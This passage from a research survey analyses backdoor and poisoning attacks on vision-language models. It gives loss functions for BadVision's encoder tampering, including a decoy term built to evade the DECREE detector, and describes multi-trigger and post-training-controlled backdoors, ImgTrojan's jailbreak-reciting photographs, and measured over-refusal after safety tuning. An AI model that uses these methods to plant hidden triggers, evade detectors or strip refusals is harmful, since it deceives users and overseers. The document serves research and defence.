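*ProjLens*, which trained only the connector, provides a partly independent test of the size explanation. Noise over the whole image produced refusals 91.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for local noise and 1.5% for a small patch, as that explanation predicts. But a colour patch at a fixed position made the model append the attacker's sentence to 98.3% of its captions, and an icon at random positions made it describe a different picture 97.0% of the time. These results show that a trigger needn't be large, but the experiments used different datasets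 and goals, so they don't show why some small triggers succeeded.

A trigger's success seems to depend more on how far and how consistently it moves the features than on its size. Size helps, but VL-Trojan's ablation also raised a patch's success by changing its pattern. *ProjLens* also trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered from clean images by their features after the connector. Its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, where 100 is perfect) were 71 to 98 for the four backdoors that worked, but 19 for the small patch. However, the classifier takes as input the average of all the feature vectors, which dilutes any change that affects only a few of them, so the test was inherently harder for small triggers.

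Much of the difference between triggers disappears with more poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* repeated the image attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 poisoned examples, a rate of 5%. The blended picture then produced refusals 99.4% of the time, the waves 98.8% and the noise patch 99.0%. The patch had failed completely with a fifth as many examples. Its improvement, like the gain from extra training passes described earlier, is what one would expect if the model learns this trigger slowly.

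A gap between the triggers remained at 5% when the attack aimed to make the model describe the Mona Lisa instead of the user's picture. The patch succeeded 65.4% of the time, the waves 92.3% and the blended picture 98.1%. The trigger's size may well matter here, since the model has to disregard everything else in the image and a patch leaves most of it intact.

### Which parts of the model can hold a backdoor

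*BackdoorVLM* also varied the parts that trained, using the noise patch at a 5% poison rate. The table shows success rates with the trigger.

| Parts trained | Refusal | Appended sentence | Car → banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
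| All three | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and connector, LoRA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| All three, LoRA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The row for the language model and connector appears to use the same settings as the 5% comparison of image triggers, but their results differ by 6 to 7 percentage points on the banana and Mona Lisa tasks.

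The refusal goal worked whichever part was trained, because a refusal is the same string for every image and the model only has to detect the trigger. For the Mona Lisa goal, training only the encoder worked much better than training only the language model, because an encoder can learn to give triggered images the features of a different picture. Training only the language model worked better for the banana goal, where the answer has to remain a sensible description of the scene with one noun replaced. That is difficult to achieve by changing the image features.

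Training all three parts with LoRA produced a weak backdoor. The model said "banana" 12.8% of the time even without the trigger, and the trigger raised that rate by only about 8 percentage points.

### Tampering with the encoder itself

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the vision encoder before anyone builds a VLM with it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes one such attack, BadVision. The attacker downloads a public encoder, alters it and publishes the result. Any VLM that uses the altered encoder inherits the backdoor. This is a training-level attack on the encoder, but the attacker needs no knowledge of the VLM or its training data.

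First, the attacker searches for a faint pattern, with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255, that moves the features of any image towards those of a chosen target image. Next, the attacker trains a copy $F'$ of the clean encoder $F$ to minimise

$$-\cos\big(F'(I_\tau), F(I^*)\big) - \lambda_1 \cos\big(F'(I), F(I)\big) - \lambda_2 \cos\big(F'(I_\delta), F(I_\delta)\big)$$

$I^*$ is the target image. The first term gives triggered images the target's features, and the second keeps the features of clean images unchanged. In the third term, $I_\delta$ is an image with a decoy pattern. The attacker optimises this pattern during training to make the features of different images cluster. Minimising the third term trains the encoder to respond to the decoy as a clean encoder would.

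The third term is a decoy meant to defeat DECREE, a detector that searches for a small pattern with the same clustering effect. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and flags an encoder that scores below 0.1. The altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean one at 0.223. Without the decoy term, it scored 0.051 and would have been flagged.

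Liu and Zhang used 5,000 images to alter the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When the input contained the trigger pattern, the altered models described the target image 98% to 100% of the time on five datasets. With unaltered encoders, the pattern worked 10% to 53% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and almost never on MiniGPT-4. On clean images, the altered LLaVA-1.5 scored an average of 1.4 points lower across eight benchmarks.

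The VLM's language model generates the answers, so they aren't limited to a sentence the attacker prepared. If the target is a photograph of an empty road, the model can give consistent answers to a series of questions about that road.

The altered encoder also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 without further training, again with a 100% success rate. For comparison, Liu and Zhang poisoned instruction data with a patch trigger, which required training each model separately. That attack succeeded 86% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 66% on the larger one.

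A developer who trains the encoder might weaken the backdoor. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Visual instruction tuning with an unfrozen encoder can involve far more examples and a different loss, so this result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive it.

*BackdoorVLM* reports a success rate of 52.7% for BadVision on the Mona Lisa task, compared with 85.6% when ordinary instruction tuning on poisoned data trained the same encoder. But the benchmark used its noise patch as the trigger for every method in that comparison, which would have removed BadVision's optimised pattern. In Liu and Zhang's own ablation, training the encoder without first optimising the pattern reduced the similarity between triggered images and the target from 0.81 to 0.66. The 85.6% result also shows that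 an attacker who can only contribute instruction examples may be able to alter the encoder if the developer trains it.

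## What a trigger can make the model say

A triggered answer can ignore the image and the question, as a fixed refusal does, or fit them so well that only someone who knows the right answer would notice the error. A closer fit is harder to produce because the model must respond to the trigger and still write a sensible sentence about the image.

### A fixed phrase in a normal caption

TrojVLM and VLOOD make the model describe the image as usual but insert a fixed sentence into the description. Both use a patch as the trigger and train only the layers between the vision encoder and the language model. The inserted sentence is "Bad model with backdoor injection", a placeholder that a real attacker might replace with an advertisement. VLOOD's attacker has no access to the target's training data and uses data from a different distribution. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) measured success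 rates of 98.2% for TrojVLM and 93.2% for VLOOD.

Both attacks add tailored losses, which TrojVLM uses to keep the description coherent around the inserted sentence. An attacker who controls only the data can't add a loss, but the ordinary training loss already does much to keep the description coherent. If 14 tokens of a poisoned response correctly describe the picture and 6 belong to the attacker's sentence, 14 of the 20 terms in the loss reward a correct description.

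*BackdoorVLM* shows that poisoned data alone can be enough to make a model add the sentence at the end of its description. At a poison rate of about 1%, the blended picture made LLaVA-1.5-7B do this 93.5% of the time. The benchmark didn't test inserting the sentence in the middle, which is probably harder because the model then has to resume the description it interrupted.

It is also unclear how much the tailored losses protect ordinary performance. Tran and Nguyen adapted TrojVLM and VLOOD to a different goal and poisoned half the training examples. On ordinary VQA v2 questions, the small VLM BLIP scored 57.3 with TrojVLM and 55.0 with VLOOD, compared with 58.7 after plain fine-tuning on the poisoned data. On another question set, OK-VQA, LLaVA scored slightly higher with both attacks than with plain fine-tuning.

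### Replacing one word

BadToken can add text to the answer or replace a concept in it. It trains all parts of the model with LoRA and combines three losses. The effectiveness and utility losses shift the emphasis between poisoned and clean examples. The embedding loss is the penalty mentioned earlier for drifting from a clean encoder and connector.

An attacker who controls only the training data could imitate the first two. Submitting a poisoned example three times has the same effect on the total loss as tripling its weight, although duplicates are easy to find. Correctly labelled examples of the same subject, without the trigger, help preserve the model's ordinary answers. The attacker could not use the embedding loss, because it requires a clean copy of the model inside the training run.

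BadToken's losses did not help when *BackdoorVLM* re-ran the attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a noise patch and a 5% poison rate. The model gave a fixed refusal for 99.9% of triggered images, but it scored 65.6 on ordinary questions, compared with 72.4 after plain LoRA training of the same parts. When trained to say "banana" instead of "car", it did so 25.7% of the time with the trigger and 20.3% without. The re-run kept the original loss weights but changed the trigger and the data, so the weights may have been wrong for this setting.

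### Which behaviours are harder to implant

*BackdoorVLM* sorts the attacker's goals into five categories. Targeted refusal gives the same refusal to every request, malicious injection appends a fixed sentence, and concept substitution replaces one concept with another. Perceptual hijack makes the model answer as if it had received a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa. Jailbreak removes the model's refusals. The table shows success rates for the other four categories at a poison rate of about 1%.

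| Trigger and model | Refusal | Appended sentence | Mona Lisa | Car → banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 73.0% |
| Made-up word, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 77.5% |
| VL-Trojan's patch and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 68.3% |
| VL-Trojan's patch and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 55.9% |
| Blended picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 70.2% |
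| Blended picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.3% | 29.9% | 72.2% | 36.3% |

None of the twelve attacks exceeded 77.5% on concept substitution with either model. The refusal scored highest even though it had to match the attacker's string exactly, so strict scoring can't explain the lower substitution scores. The gap remained when the poisoning rate was raised to 5%, where the three image triggers that the benchmark re-tested on LLaVA-1.5 produced the appended sentence 97% to 100% of the time and the banana only 68% to 78%.

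One likely reason is that the trigger has to take effect at different points in the answer. Once the model has written the first words of a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically. To substitute a concept, the model has to begin an ordinary description of the scene and then change the word that names the concept. The correctly labelled pictures of cars in the benchmark's training data also make substitution harder.

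Appending a sentence also requires the trigger to take effect late, after a complete normal answer. This may be why the blended picture produced the added sentence only 29.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, less often than it produced the banana.

These attacks seem to reduce ordinary performance only slightly. LLaVA-1.5 scored 75.1 to 75.3 on VQA v2 after poisoning, compared with 76.7 before, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 81.5 to 81.9, compared with 83.1. The earlier scores are from the original models, before any fine-tuning on the benchmark's data, so fine-tuning on clean examples alone might have caused the same drop.

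### Answering a different question

In Phantasia (Tran and Nguyen, April 2026), the trigger makes the model answer a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the one the user asked. In the main experiments, the triggered model writes an advertising slogan when asked for a caption and names the most prominent colours when asked anything else. Its answers therefore vary from image to image.

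The trigger is faint random noise that resembles camera noise in poor light. Tran and Nguyen consider this resemblance an advantage because the backdoor could then activate on ordinary photographs. Such activations could also lead users to discover the backdoor.

The attacker controls the training run and proceeds in three steps:

1. LLaVA answers the attacker's question for each training image.
2. A copy of the victim model, called the teacher, trains on triggered images paired with the attacker's question and these answers, along with clean examples.
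3. The victim trains on the same triggered images and answers, but paired with the user's question.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ is the squared difference between the victim's and the teacher's attention over the image, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}$ measures how far the victim's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. Both weights are 1.

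The plain fine-tuning baseline trains on triggered images, the user's questions and the attacker's answers using only the ordinary loss, so comparing against it shows what the extra loss terms contribute. The table gives results on OK-VQA, where success measures how similar the model's answer on a triggered image is to the attacker's.

| Model | Success, Phantasia | Success, plain fine-tuning | Clean score, Phantasia | Clean score, plain fine-tuning |
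|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1% | 72.7% | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 68.5% | 65.5% | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| LLaVA | 43.1% | 41.1% | 35.5 | 34.2 |

Apart from BLIP-2's clean score, the differences are small, so most of the behaviour comes from the examples, not the added losses. A data-level attacker could submit the same examples. But the experiments used 1,000 poisoned examples, half of the training set, and trained on them for 10 to 20 passes, so they don't show whether the behaviour would form at the 1% rate used in *BackdoorVLM*. Tran and Nguyen don't report scores for an unpoisoned model, so the effect of poisoning on ordinary performance is unknown.

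Success on captions looks much lower, at 20.4% for BLIP on the Flickr8k photographs, because two good slogans for the same picture may have few words in common. But an automatic judge rated all the triggered outputs as following the attacker's goal, and it did the same for plain fine-tuning.

The attacker's choice of question is limited. If the hidden question were which sport the people are playing, it would have no answer for most images, and the model would repeatedly respond that there is none. Tran and Nguyen therefore require a question that applies to at least 80% of images. Many such questions, like the one about colours, are harmless.

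### Whether anyone would notice

Tran and Nguyen argue that fluent answers tied to the image are harder to detect, and they test this with two automatic filters. The first, ONION-R, uses a language model to compute an output's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is. If perplexity is above a threshold, the filter removes the word whose deletion lowers it most. It repeats this, then deletes everything between the first and last words removed.

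ONION-R reduced TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. It removed nothing from Phantasia's answers. But TrojVLM and VLOOD inserted a bizarre sentence that no real attacker would choose. A sentence recommending a brand of coffee would probably raise perplexity less, especially in a caption for a photo of a café.

ONION-R also isn't given the image or the question. Someone who asks what animal is in a photograph and is told "green and brown" will notice the problem immediately, however natural the words are. A second model that checked whether the answer addresses the question would probably detect it too.

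The second filter, STRIP-P, blends the input with five other images and measures the perplexity of the resulting answers. A fixed output stays the same across blends, while Phantasia's output changes with the picture. STRIP-P still reliably detected Phantasia when the attacker's question required a different kind of answer from the user's, such as two words instead of a full caption. Phantasia evaded detection only when both questions required the same kind of answer.

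Phantasia's results support the claim that varied, natural text evades filters designed to find fixed or odd text. They don't show that the answers would fool people, because nobody showed them to human readers. People would probably find it hardest to spot an answer that addresses their question but is slightly wrong. Tran and Nguyen give the example of a driving model that names the second-closest object when asked for the closest, but they didn't test it.

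Perceptual hijack has the opposite weakness, because its answers don't fit the picture. In *BackdoorVLM*'s training data, the responses include a remark that the question doesn't match the Mona Lisa. A user looking at a photograph of a dog would find this strange, but software that passes the answer on without checking the image would not detect the mismatch.

### Several triggers in one model

A single model can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger and output, but a trigger may produce the output meant for another. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports both the success rate and a target confusion rate, which is the share of triggered images for which this happens.

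The simplified model used earlier for a single trigger shows why confusion arises. Suppose two triggers shift an image's features by $d_1$ and $d_2$. Training on the first adds $c\,(F(I) + d_1)$ to the weights for its output, and training on the second subtracts $c\,(F(I) + d_2)$ from the same weights. The gap between the scores that the two triggered images get for the first output then grows by

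$$c \, \lVert d_1 - d_2 \rVert^2$$

Two triggers that each shift the features far from those of clean images can still be hard for the model to tell apart if the shifts point in nearly the same direction. If both shifts have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2. If they are at right angles, the squared distance is 2, and the model learns to tell the triggers apart ten times as fast.

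MTAttack optimises all the triggers together to keep them apart. Each trigger is a pattern over the whole image, with no pixel value changing by more than 24/255. Let $s(i, k)$ be the cosine similarity between the features of an image with trigger $i$ and a learned reference point for trigger $k$, where $k = 0$ stands for clean images. With $N$ triggers, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \log\big(e^{s(i,0)} + e^{s(i,1)} + \dots + e^{s(i,N)}\big) - s(i,i) \Big]$$

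averaged over 1,200 images. This pushes each triggered image towards its own reference point and away from the others. A second term, with a small weight, pulls the features of each group closer together. The attacker needs a copy of the vision encoder but otherwise only contributes data.

Wang and colleagues used 3,200 poisoned images, 800 for each of four triggers, but don't give a poison rate. Each trigger made the model produce a prepared description of one public figure, such as Joe Biden at a veterans' memorial. The table shows success and confusion rates on Flickr30K photographs.

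| Model | MTAttack | VL-Trojan's patterns | Blended pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 99.0% / 0.2% | 75.8% / 22.5% | 72.0% / 27.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.1% / 1.9% | 92.2% / 7.7% | 92.4% / 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6% / 4.3% | 40.8% / 46.2% | 45.5% / 46.1% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the two rates add up to nearly 100% for every method, so the triggers almost always activated a backdoor, and nearly every failure was a mix-up. Four variations of a Hello Kitty picture were distinct enough for this model, so an attacker would gain little from the optimisation. Qwen2.5-VL often gave the wrong output without the optimisation, but all four backdoors were usable with it.

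With eight triggers and 6,400 poisoned images, MTAttack still succeeded 96.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. The model's captioning score on clean images fell from 71.2 with one trigger to 66.9 with eight on Flickr30K, and from 127.3 to 125.6 on COCO. The number of poisoned images also rose sixteenfold, so the extra triggers may not be the cause of the drop.

An attacker can optimise the triggers without knowing the outputs. Wang and colleagues kept the same triggers but switched the outputs to road sign descriptions or website links. Four-trigger attacks on Qwen2.5-VL then succeeded more than 96% of the time. The attacker still had to choose the outputs before the victim trained the model.

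### Choosing the output after training

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) removes that restriction. The attacker pastes small pictures into the corners of training images and replaces each caption with a description of the small picture. Because the pasted pictures vary, the model can't memorise one trigger and one output, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

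After training, the attacker chooses a caption, finds or generates a picture that matches it, and pastes that into the corner of any image. To hide the picture $t$, the attacker can replace it with faint noise $\delta$ that has nearly the same effect on a public encoder $\Phi$:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert \Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x \oplus t) \rVert_2$$

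Here $x \oplus t$ is the image $x$ with the picture pasted in, and $\delta$ changes only the corner. This is feature collision again, but applied to the image given to the model at inference. Alternatively, an abstract patch can produce the picture's features without looking like the picture.

Lin and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples into the 3,500 image descriptions that Xu and colleagues had used for Shadowcast. They tested the model on Flickr8k photographs that were not in its training data. An attack counted as successful if a sentence-comparison model gave the output and the target caption a similarity of at least 0.6.

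| Trigger in the corner | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible picture | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 43.3% |
| Abstract patch | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 2.0% |
| Noise, ε = 16/255 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 1.7% |
| Noise, ε = 8/255 | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 0.7% |

The unpoisoned model's 43.3% helps explain why the attack generalises. The model can already describe a small picture in the corner, so poisoning only has to train it to describe nothing else. The hidden triggers are better evidence of a backdoor, because they have almost no effect on an unpoisoned model. The poisoned LLaVA-1.6 scored 60.5 on GQA, compared with 60.2 for the clean model.

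In a further test, Lin and colleagues generated a picture for each of 200 captions. The noise triggers made from these pictures succeeded 83.7% of the time at ε = 16/255. Optimising one trigger over 80 images took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

This is a data-level attack, but a reviewer could easily spot the poisoned training images because they have visible pictures pasted into them and captions that describe the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues leave the problem of hiding them to future work.

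The attacker also controls the subject of the caption better than its details. In one printed example, the target caption described a mostly white pig lying on the ground, but the model described a pig with a dark, glossy coat. The output still counted as a success, with a similarity of 0.92. The target must be something a picture can show, so an attacker could use this method to make a model report a pig that isn't there, but there is no obvious way to use it to make the model argue that pork is healthy.

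## Poisoned captions that switch off safety behaviour

A VLM usually refuses requests for dangerous or illegal help because its language model learned to refuse before being connected to a vision encoder. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those refusals, often a paragraph telling the model to play a character without rules. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put such paragraphs into the training data so that an ordinary photograph can later trigger the jailbreak.

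### A photograph that stands in for a text

The attacker leaves the image as it is and replaces its caption with a jailbreak text. During instruction tuning, the model receives the image, an instruction to describe it in detail, and the jailbreak text as the desired response. It learns to "describe" this photograph by writing out the text. The attacker then uses the finished model in two rounds:

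1. The attacker submits the photograph and asks for a description. The model writes the jailbreak text.
2. The attacker asks the harmful question. The jailbreak text is now part of the conversation, so the model reads it together with the question.

The trigger is the whole photograph, so the attacker doesn't need to type any text that a filter on user messages would detect. This is a dirty-label attack because anyone who compares the caption with the picture can see that they don't match.

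Tao and colleagues took two jailbreak prompts from a public website where users voted for the ones that worked. One tells the model to act as the opposite of its normal self, and the other asks for a fictional character's answer. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,198 images with descriptions written by GPT-4V, after replacing 92, 9, 5 or 1 of the descriptions with a jailbreak prompt. The poison rates therefore ranged from 0.01% to 1%, although the paper's own table lists them as a hundred times lower. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each answer was harmful, and agreed with people on 91% of a sample. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer.

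| Condition | Opposite-self text | Fictional-character text |
|---|---|---|
| 92 poisoned images | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| 9 poisoned images | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 poisoned images | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 poisoned image | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Unmodified model, user types the text | 48.6% | 69.2% |

Without any jailbreak, the unmodified model gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, and a model tuned on the same data without poison did so 8.8% of the time.

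The one-image result is uncertain because it may rest on only five answers. Tao and colleagues don't report how many questions they asked, but their percentages fit about five per poisoned image. The rates for five images match fractions with a denominator of 24 or 25, and those for nine images match fractions with a denominator of 44 or 45. If they asked five questions in the one-image test, 60.0% means three harmful answers. A model that complies 8.8% of the time would have only about a 0.6% chance of that result, so the single image probably did increase compliance. But the true rate could be almost anywhere between 15% and 95%.

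The apparent benefit of more poison also depends on the judge. When Tao and colleagues had another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rate the answers for the opposite-self text, success was 80.0% with one image and 44.6% with 92.

The photograph has little effect until the model has recited the text. When the attacker skipped the first round and asked the harmful question immediately, the success rate with 92 images fell to 20.3% for the opposite-self text and 0.4% for the other text. A developer who scanned the model's outputs for known jailbreaks might therefore catch the attack in the first round.

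How well the recited text works on the tuned model also limits the attack. The fictional-character text succeeded 69.2% of the time when a user typed it into the unmodified model, but only 22.4% on the model poisoned with it. For the opposite-self text, the success rate rose from 48.6% on the unmodified model to 81.2% on the poisoned one. This probably explains most of the difference between the table's two columns.

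Tests of ordinary performance did not reveal the poisoning. With 92 images and the opposite-self text, the model scored 6.8 and 7.1 on two measures of caption quality, compared with 6.8 and 6.9 after clean tuning. On 1,000 visual questions it scored 44.6, compared with 43.9.

The attack was weaker on other models. With nine poisoned images, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the unmodified model. On questions chosen because the typed jailbreak text always worked on them, Qwen-VL-Chat gave harmful answers 23% to 30% of the time at a 1% poison rate, compared with 11.3% for the unmodified model. Tao and colleagues suggest that the markers Qwen uses to separate speakers help it distinguish jailbreak text it generated from text supplied by the user.

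### Where the backdoor forms and whether clean data removes it

To locate the backdoor, Tao and colleagues trained one part of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time on the data with 92 poisoned images. Training only the connector gave success rates of 22.3% for the opposite-self text and 8.8% for the other, about the same as in the unpoisoned models. Training only the middle four layers of the language model gave 65.2% and 62.7%, compared with 44.7% and 14.3% for the first four layers and 44.9% and 31.6% for the last four. Palacios and colleagues found that most of the useful learning in clean instruction tuning also takes place in the middle layers.

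Tao and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned models on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data. They conclude that the backdoor persists, because success held up or rose in three of four settings.

| Text and method | Before clean tuning | After clean tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-self, two rounds | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Opposite-self, one round | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Fictional character, two rounds | 28.1% | 39.6% |
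| Fictional character, one round | 0.4% | 28.4% |

Training on LLaVA's own data may simply have restored LLaVA's usual behaviour, including its readiness to answer harmful questions. That explanation fits these numbers at least as well. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time with no jailbreak, and three of the four final rates are close to that, with only the 39.6% clearly higher. The strongest version of the attack lost nearly all its effect, and the caption scores fell back towards those of the unmodified model. Asking the same questions with an ordinary photograph would show how much of the remaining compliance the backdoor causes, but Tao and colleagues don't report that test.

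### Backdoored models that look safer than the original

*BackdoorVLM* does report results both with and without the trigger. For its jailbreak goal, the attacker pairs 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger with compliant answers, generated by forcing LLaVA-1.5 to begin with an agreeable phrase. In its version of ImgTrojan, a fixed photograph leads directly to the compliant answer, with no text for the model to recite first. The table shows how often each model complied at a poison rate of about 1%.

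| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B, without → with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35.6% | 7.5% |
| Made-up word | 0.0% → 99.7% | 1.1% → 100.0% |
| ImgTrojan's photograph | 0.0% → 99.7% | 0.0% → 100.0% |
| Blended picture | 0.0% → 95.4% | 5.6% → 69.0% |
| Noise patch | 26.1% → 32.3% | 15.4% → 37.2% |
| Waves (SIG) | 28.2% → 31.0% | 13.3% → 34.6% |

A compliance rate of 32.3% with the noise patch does not show that the backdoor worked, because the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 already complied in more than a third of cases. The patch raised the poisoned model's compliance by only 6 percentage points. At a poison rate of 5%, the backdoor did work, and the patch raised compliance from 0.3% to 99.7%.

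Three backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5 refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, whereas the original model complied with 35.6% of them. This is probably because the training data included a version of each harmful request without the trigger and with an explicit refusal as the response, which in effect gave the model safety training. The benchmark had added correctly labelled cars for the banana task in the same way. A developer who ran an ordinary safety test before and after tuning might conclude that tuning had made the model safer.

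The benchmark counts an answer as a success if it opens with one of the phrases from the benchmark's training data. An unmodified model never learned those phrases and could comply in other words, so its rates of 35.6% and 7.5% are only roughly comparable with the others. A model could also open with such a phrase and then say nothing useful, which would still count as a success.

### Losing refusals without an attacker

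Tuning on data that nobody tampered with can also make a model refuse less often. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the same 200 unsafe questions, without images, to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of them and LLaVA 26.5%.

Part of the cause was harmful material that had entered the data by accident. An automatic classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's 665,000 training examples, about 0.04%. When Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained the model, it still failed to refuse 22.5%. The flagged examples account for about 4 of the 17 percentage points, though the classifier may have missed others. Visual instruction tuning also seems to have made the model more compliant in general. The tuned model answered 91.2% of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to shoot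 a photo, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, attribute this to the make-up of the data. Nearly every response in a visual instruction set does what the instruction asks, so the model is rarely trained to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) instead blames a gap between image and text features that forms in pretraining, and notes that even a blank image can weaken refusals. That gap can't explain Zong and colleagues' result, because their questions came without images. Both causes may operate when a user attaches an image.

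Harmless tuning doesn't always have this effect. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, tuning on clean descriptions lowered the rate of harmful answers from 21.6% to 8.8%, perhaps because a model trained only to describe pictures tends to describe them whatever it is asked.

### Telling poisoning from accidental loss

To separate the two causes, an evaluator needs a clean-tuned control: a copy of the original model trained in the same way on the same data without the suspect examples. Write $r$ for the share of harmful requests a model answers, with subscripts $O$ for the original model, $C$ for the clean-tuned control and $P$ for the poisoned model, and add $\tau$ when the trigger is present. Then

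$$\text{accidental loss} = r_C - r_O$$

$$\text{backdoor effect} = (r_{P,\tau} - r_P) - (r_{C,\tau} - r_C)$$

The last bracket removes any effect the trigger has on a model that was never poisoned. Suppose the original model answers 10% of harmful requests, and the control answers 25% without the trigger and 27% with it. If the poisoned model answers 24% without the trigger and 95% with it, harmless tuning added 15 percentage points to the rate of answering harmful requests and the backdoor added 69.

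*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on irrelevant image properties and on how the software attaches the image, so the evaluator should also use the same image in each pair of tests. This is impossible with ImgTrojan because the image is the trigger, which makes the control's answers to the same photograph especially important.

Tao and colleagues tuned a control model on clean data but did not report how often the poisoned model complied without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* reports that rate, but its "clean" model is the original before any tuning. In its noise patch run, Qwen2.5-VL's compliance without the trigger rose from 7.5% to 15.4%. The poisoned examples could have taught the model to comply even without the patch, or ordinary tuning could have caused the increase.

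Newer studies don't close this gap for VLMs. *TamperBench* (2026) includes both backdoor tuning and harmless tuning, but only for text-only models. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used harmful data without a trigger. They tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that pair faces with racist stereotypes, then asked it unrelated questions. Its misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with images and to 41.2 on questions without. An ordinary safety test would reveal this kind of poisoning, particularly if the test includes images, but would not reveal a backdoor. Gulati and Raval compare the tuned model with the model before tuning, but harmless tuning is unlikely to explain such a large change.

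An attacker could also make poisoning look like an accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes rewriting harmless instructions until a text-only model tends to refuse them, then pairing them with their original harmless answers. Training on these pairs weakened the model's safety, while training on the original instructions barely changed its harmfulness score, from 1.01 to 1.00. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect from 100 selected harmless samples, and the effect largely survived further tuning. If an evaluator leaves such examples in the control data because they look harmless, the control model will lose its refusals too, and the evaluator will count the attack's effect as an accidental loss of safety.

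### Whether safety examples restore refusals

Safety examples work very well against accidental loss of safety behaviour. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 instruction-response pairs on 2,000 images, in which the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a mix of VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, a test that moves harmful content into the image, fell from 96.4% to 0.2%. It stayed at 0.2% when they replaced VLGuard's harmful images with random harmless ones. They also report large gains from teaching the model to refuse harmless medical questions, and conclude that instruction tuning had obscured the model's safety training without erasing it.

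The drawback is that the model refuses too much. In Wang and colleagues' test, the share of harmless questions it answered fell from 92.0% to 77.2%, and to 52.0% without the ordinary examples. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 95.0% of harmless requests in one test after VLGuard tuning, up from 21.0%, according to figures cited in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Safety examples don't appear to restore refusals when a trigger is present. The refusals in *BackdoorVLM*'s training data are effectively safety examples, yet the made-up word still produced compliance at least 99.7% of the time on both models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on text alone, with as many refusals of harmful questions without the trigger as poisoned examples. The backdoor still formed, and adding more harmless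 data made little difference.

Training examples of refusals may strengthen a backdoor if they lack the trigger, because they can make the model rely on the trigger. To counteract the backdoor directly, the developer would need examples of refusals that include the trigger, and so would need to know what it is.

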